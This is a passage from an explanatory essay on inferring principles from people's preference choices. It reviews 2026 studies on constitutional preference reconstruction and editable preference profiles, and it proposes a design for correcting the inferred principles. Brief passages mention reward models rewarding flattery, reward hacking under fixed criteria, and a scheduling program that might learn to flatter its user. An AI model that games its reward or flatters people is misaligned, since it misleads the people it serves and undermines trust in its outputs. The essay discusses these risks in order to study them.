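It also finds patterns that few people would defend. In two large collections, people chose the "overly lengthy" answer in about 57% of the pairs where that description applied. In another, they chose the answer with a numbered list in 73% of such pairs. People may have used these principles to choose, but Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle can fit the choices without anyone having used it. For instance, people may prefer longer answers because they contain more facts. To test this, you could pad an answer without adding information and ask people again, as with swapping the coffee and tea cups.

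Even an accurate principle may have little to do with values. The PRISM collection includes people's conversations with chatbots about values and controversial subjects. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) compared people's choices in these conversations with their written explanations, and found that the choices mostly reflected the answers' general quality rather than whether people shared the values expressed.

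### Asking people for their reasons

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a machine can guess the wrong reason for a choice. A user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the chatbot says it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, it says it doesn't know the words "flurk" and "glooben" and asks what they mean. The second answer is longer and more precise, so a machine might infer that people like detail. But the person who chose it said the first answer sounded snarky and dismissive.

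Their method, grounded constitutional AI, therefore starts from the reasons people wrote down when they chose. A language model rewrites the reasons as general principles, groups them, summarises each group and scores the summaries by how well they predict the choices. Bell and colleagues then add principles from a survey in which people said, before using the chatbots, how AI should behave. They include the survey because people explaining a choice rarely mention problems that chatbots already avoid. Only 0.7% of the reasons for particular choices mentioned fairness or something similar, compared with 11.5% of the survey answers.

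They produced a list of ten principles, half from each source, and compared it with ten principles inferred from choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred the grounded one for their own use and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. But another 50 people, who rated principles one at a time, showed no significant preference on either question. They rated the principles inferred from choices slightly higher for fairness (4.33 out of 5, versus 4.08).

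Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. Another possible explanation is that people can't tell what a list leaves out until they see all of it. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded list, and the survey covered those subjects much more than the reasons did. Since the other list didn't draw on the survey, we can't tell how much the reasons helped. The comparison also measured which principles people liked, not which ones best predicted their choices.

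The survey answers are justifying principles, because people offered them as standards for AI to meet. The reasons for particular choices are harder to classify. Some may have produced the choice, while others may be plausible stories told afterwards, like the earrings in the choice-blindness experiment. One check is whether stated reasons predict anything new. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, collected criteria from the public for judging answers to contested questions. Scores based on these criteria predicted how people ranked answers outside the original sample, so the criteria held at least some information about people's preferences.

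### Sentences that people can edit

A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, and probably doesn't care that Brown comes first in the alphabet. People see this at once, but a standard preference model treats every difference between two options as a possible reason. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to narrow the possibilities. For many pairs of options, the language model lists reasons to choose each one, then condenses these reasons into ten or fifteen dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. The paper then links each dimension to the numbers that represent an option in the preference model. The preference model estimates how much a person cares about these dimensions and ignores all other differences.

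After each choice, the program can put its three most relevant guesses into words, for example that you love emotional films or are indifferent to suspense. You can remove a wrong guess or change it. The program then looks for weights θ that keep the following sum small, where θ̄ stands for the weights that your feedback suggests:

(penalty for mispredicting your choices) + (μ/2) × (θ − θ̄)².

The number μ sets how much your feedback counts, and a further term keeps all the weights small. Suppose a viewer's choices suggest a weight of 2 for suspense, but she says she is indifferent to it, which is a weight of 0. The estimate is roughly a weighted average of the two. After five choices, her choices and her statement might count equally, giving 1. After 20, her choices might count four times as much as her statement, giving 1.6. In the experiments, too, feedback helped most when the program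 had seen few choices.

In the experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, with 20 choices each. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices the program hadn't seen.

| Change to the program | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Named dimensions, plus removing wrong guesses | +4.5 | −0.7 |
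| Named dimensions, plus changing wrong guesses | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The last two rows show the gain over named dimensions alone, and the −0.7 could be due to chance. Yet in all four cases with feedback, people preferred the profile that used their feedback, including the film case in which removing guesses hadn't improved the predictions. People may like a description of themselves because it repeats what they have just said. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated accuracy afterwards with different settings from those used for the profiles people saw, so the accuracy and preference results aren't strictly comparable.

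The named dimensions are reasonable candidates for the principles behind a person's choices, since they predict new choices. An edit is harder to interpret. If a man deletes "you love violent films" and keeps choosing them, he may be flattering himself about his taste, or he may be describing the taste he would like to have.

### Two lists that fit equally well

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used two language models to infer principles from the same PRISM data. The two lists of principles reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of choices that the models hadn't been given. One list favoured answers that show understanding of the user's concern and pay attention to relationships. The other favoured detailed cleaning steps, practical advice about cash flow and invitations to say more. Two lists that are each right 66% of the time could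 disagree on up to 68% of choices, if they were never wrong about the same one.

The answers a list of principles gives also depend on which model applies it and how. Clifford and colleagues tested six language models on three collections of choices. When a model read the whole list and picked an answer, it matched 64.5% of people's choices on average. When each principle cast one vote and the majority won, it matched 60.7%. The two procedures gave the same answer only 73% of the time. When two different models both classed a principle as relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time, compared with 81% for the same model asked twice. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026, and a stronger one might be more consistent. But if two lists fit someone's choices equally well, no model can determine from those choices which list she followed.

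The majority vote had matched 69.5% of the choices used to select the principles, so some of that fit was accidental. The nurse ran the same risk when she extended her price rule to include a missed supper in order to explain one verdict. Clifford and colleagues also point out that a model reading a vague list can fill the gaps with its own preferences, in which case part of its accuracy doesn't come from the list. When they rewrote weak principles using examples where those principles had failed, the majority vote's accuracy rose to 64.6%, almost level with the model's 65.5%. More of the model's accuracy now came from the list, although the predictions were hardly better than before.

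A score of 65% is hard to judge. A coin toss would get 50%, but if people split 70 to 30 on every pair, even a perfect rule would match only 70% of their choices. A good score also doesn't make a list a good explanation. *PReMISE* (2026), which studies criteria for judging chatbot answers, gives the example of twenty criteria that apply to only 3% of the questions.

Lists like these are only plausible explanations until someone tests them by changing one feature at a time. Such tests are slow with people but easy with a reward model, which a developer can query as often as necessary. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, train a program to turn a reward model's scores into readable criteria. Reward models may be the best place to look for the principles that generate choices, but those principles would explain the model's scores, which can reward flattery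 even though its developers never intended that.

### Copying choices or following principles

A machine that follows principles should cope better with new situations when the old reason still applies. If a vaccine against a new disease appears, Miriam will have made no past choices about it, but she will still want to stay healthy. The experiments so far provide little evidence about this, because they tested the programs on unseen choices from the same collections the programs had learned from. For familiar choices, a reward model may well be more accurate if it has enough data, as Findeis and colleagues accept.

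Suppose a hospital wants a program to shortlist nurses, and its managers have tended to reject applicants with foreign names. A program that copies their choices will copy the prejudice, and nobody may notice. A program that looks for principles might expose it by proposing "prefer applicants with English names". But it might propose "prefer applicants who communicate well", which could fit their past choices nearly as well. The managers would probably approve that principle and go on rejecting the same people. To find out which principle the managers are following, someone has to send in applications that are identical except for the names. Findeis and colleagues add that when several explanations fit a group's choices, malicious people could pick the one that makes the group look worst.

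Written principles are easier to correct. The nurse can cross out a sentence, but she can correct a program that copies her only by making more choices and hoping that it draws the right conclusion. She should decide which principles guide a program that books her own shifts. But when millions of people use the same chatbot, one user's edit could remove a rule that protects another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in it should agree on them. Bell and colleagues likewise treat their principles as candidates that developers should check with the people affected before using.

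Copying has the advantage of keeping the machine close to what people do. A program that adopted "interesting work before convenient hours" from the nurse's record might fill her month with night shifts on a difficult ward. One that learned from her choices would detect when she started swapping those shifts. Training a machine to satisfy written principles can make the problem worse. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) warn that fixed criteria invite reward hacking, in which a program scores well in ways nobody wanted. Fixed criteria also miss wishes that become apparent only during training. To address this, they keep adding criteria by comparing new pairs of answers.

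### Letting people correct the principles

The two designs can be combined. The machine infers principles from people's choices, and people accept, amend or reject them case by case. For the nurse's shifts, it could work like this.

1. She decides about a number of shifts before she sees any principles, and the program sets some of her decisions aside.
2. The program proposes several principles. It shows her how well each one predicts the decisions it set aside, and which ones it gets wrong.
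3. It looks for a shift about which the principles disagree, and asks her about it.
4. When a principle conflicts with one of her decisions, she can correct the decision, amend the principle, allow an exception or leave the conflict open.
5. If her later choices go against a principle she accepted, the program asks her about it again.

Suppose that "avoid night shifts" and "avoid shifts that make me miss supper" each match 26 of 30 decisions. The two principles disagree about a night shift that starts at ten, after supper. If each is as likely to be right about this shift as it was about those 30 decisions, her answer favours one of them by 26 to 4, or 6.5 to 1. A question on which the principles agree would not help her choose between them. For chatbots, Clifford and colleagues similarly suggest flagging cases where the result changes when a different model applies the same principles, so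 that people can look at them more closely.

The design's weak point is its reliance on her approval. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people liked profiles that predicted no better, and their experiments tested only part of this design, over 20 choices in a single sitting. To test her approval, the program could sometimes propose a principle that her choices contradict, after warning her that it will do so. If she accepts these principles as readily as the others, her approval is very weak evidence that a principle fits her choices.

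She may also reject a principle that predicts her well. Suppose the program finds that she takes extra shifts whenever the ward manager flatters her. She checks and finds that this is true, but she doesn't want to live that way. The program should then keep the principle for predicting what she will do, so that it can warn her when the manager is about to flatter her. But it shouldn't use the principle to decide what to offer her, because it might learn to flatter her itself. It therefore needs one list of the principles that explain her choices and another of the principles she wants it to follow.
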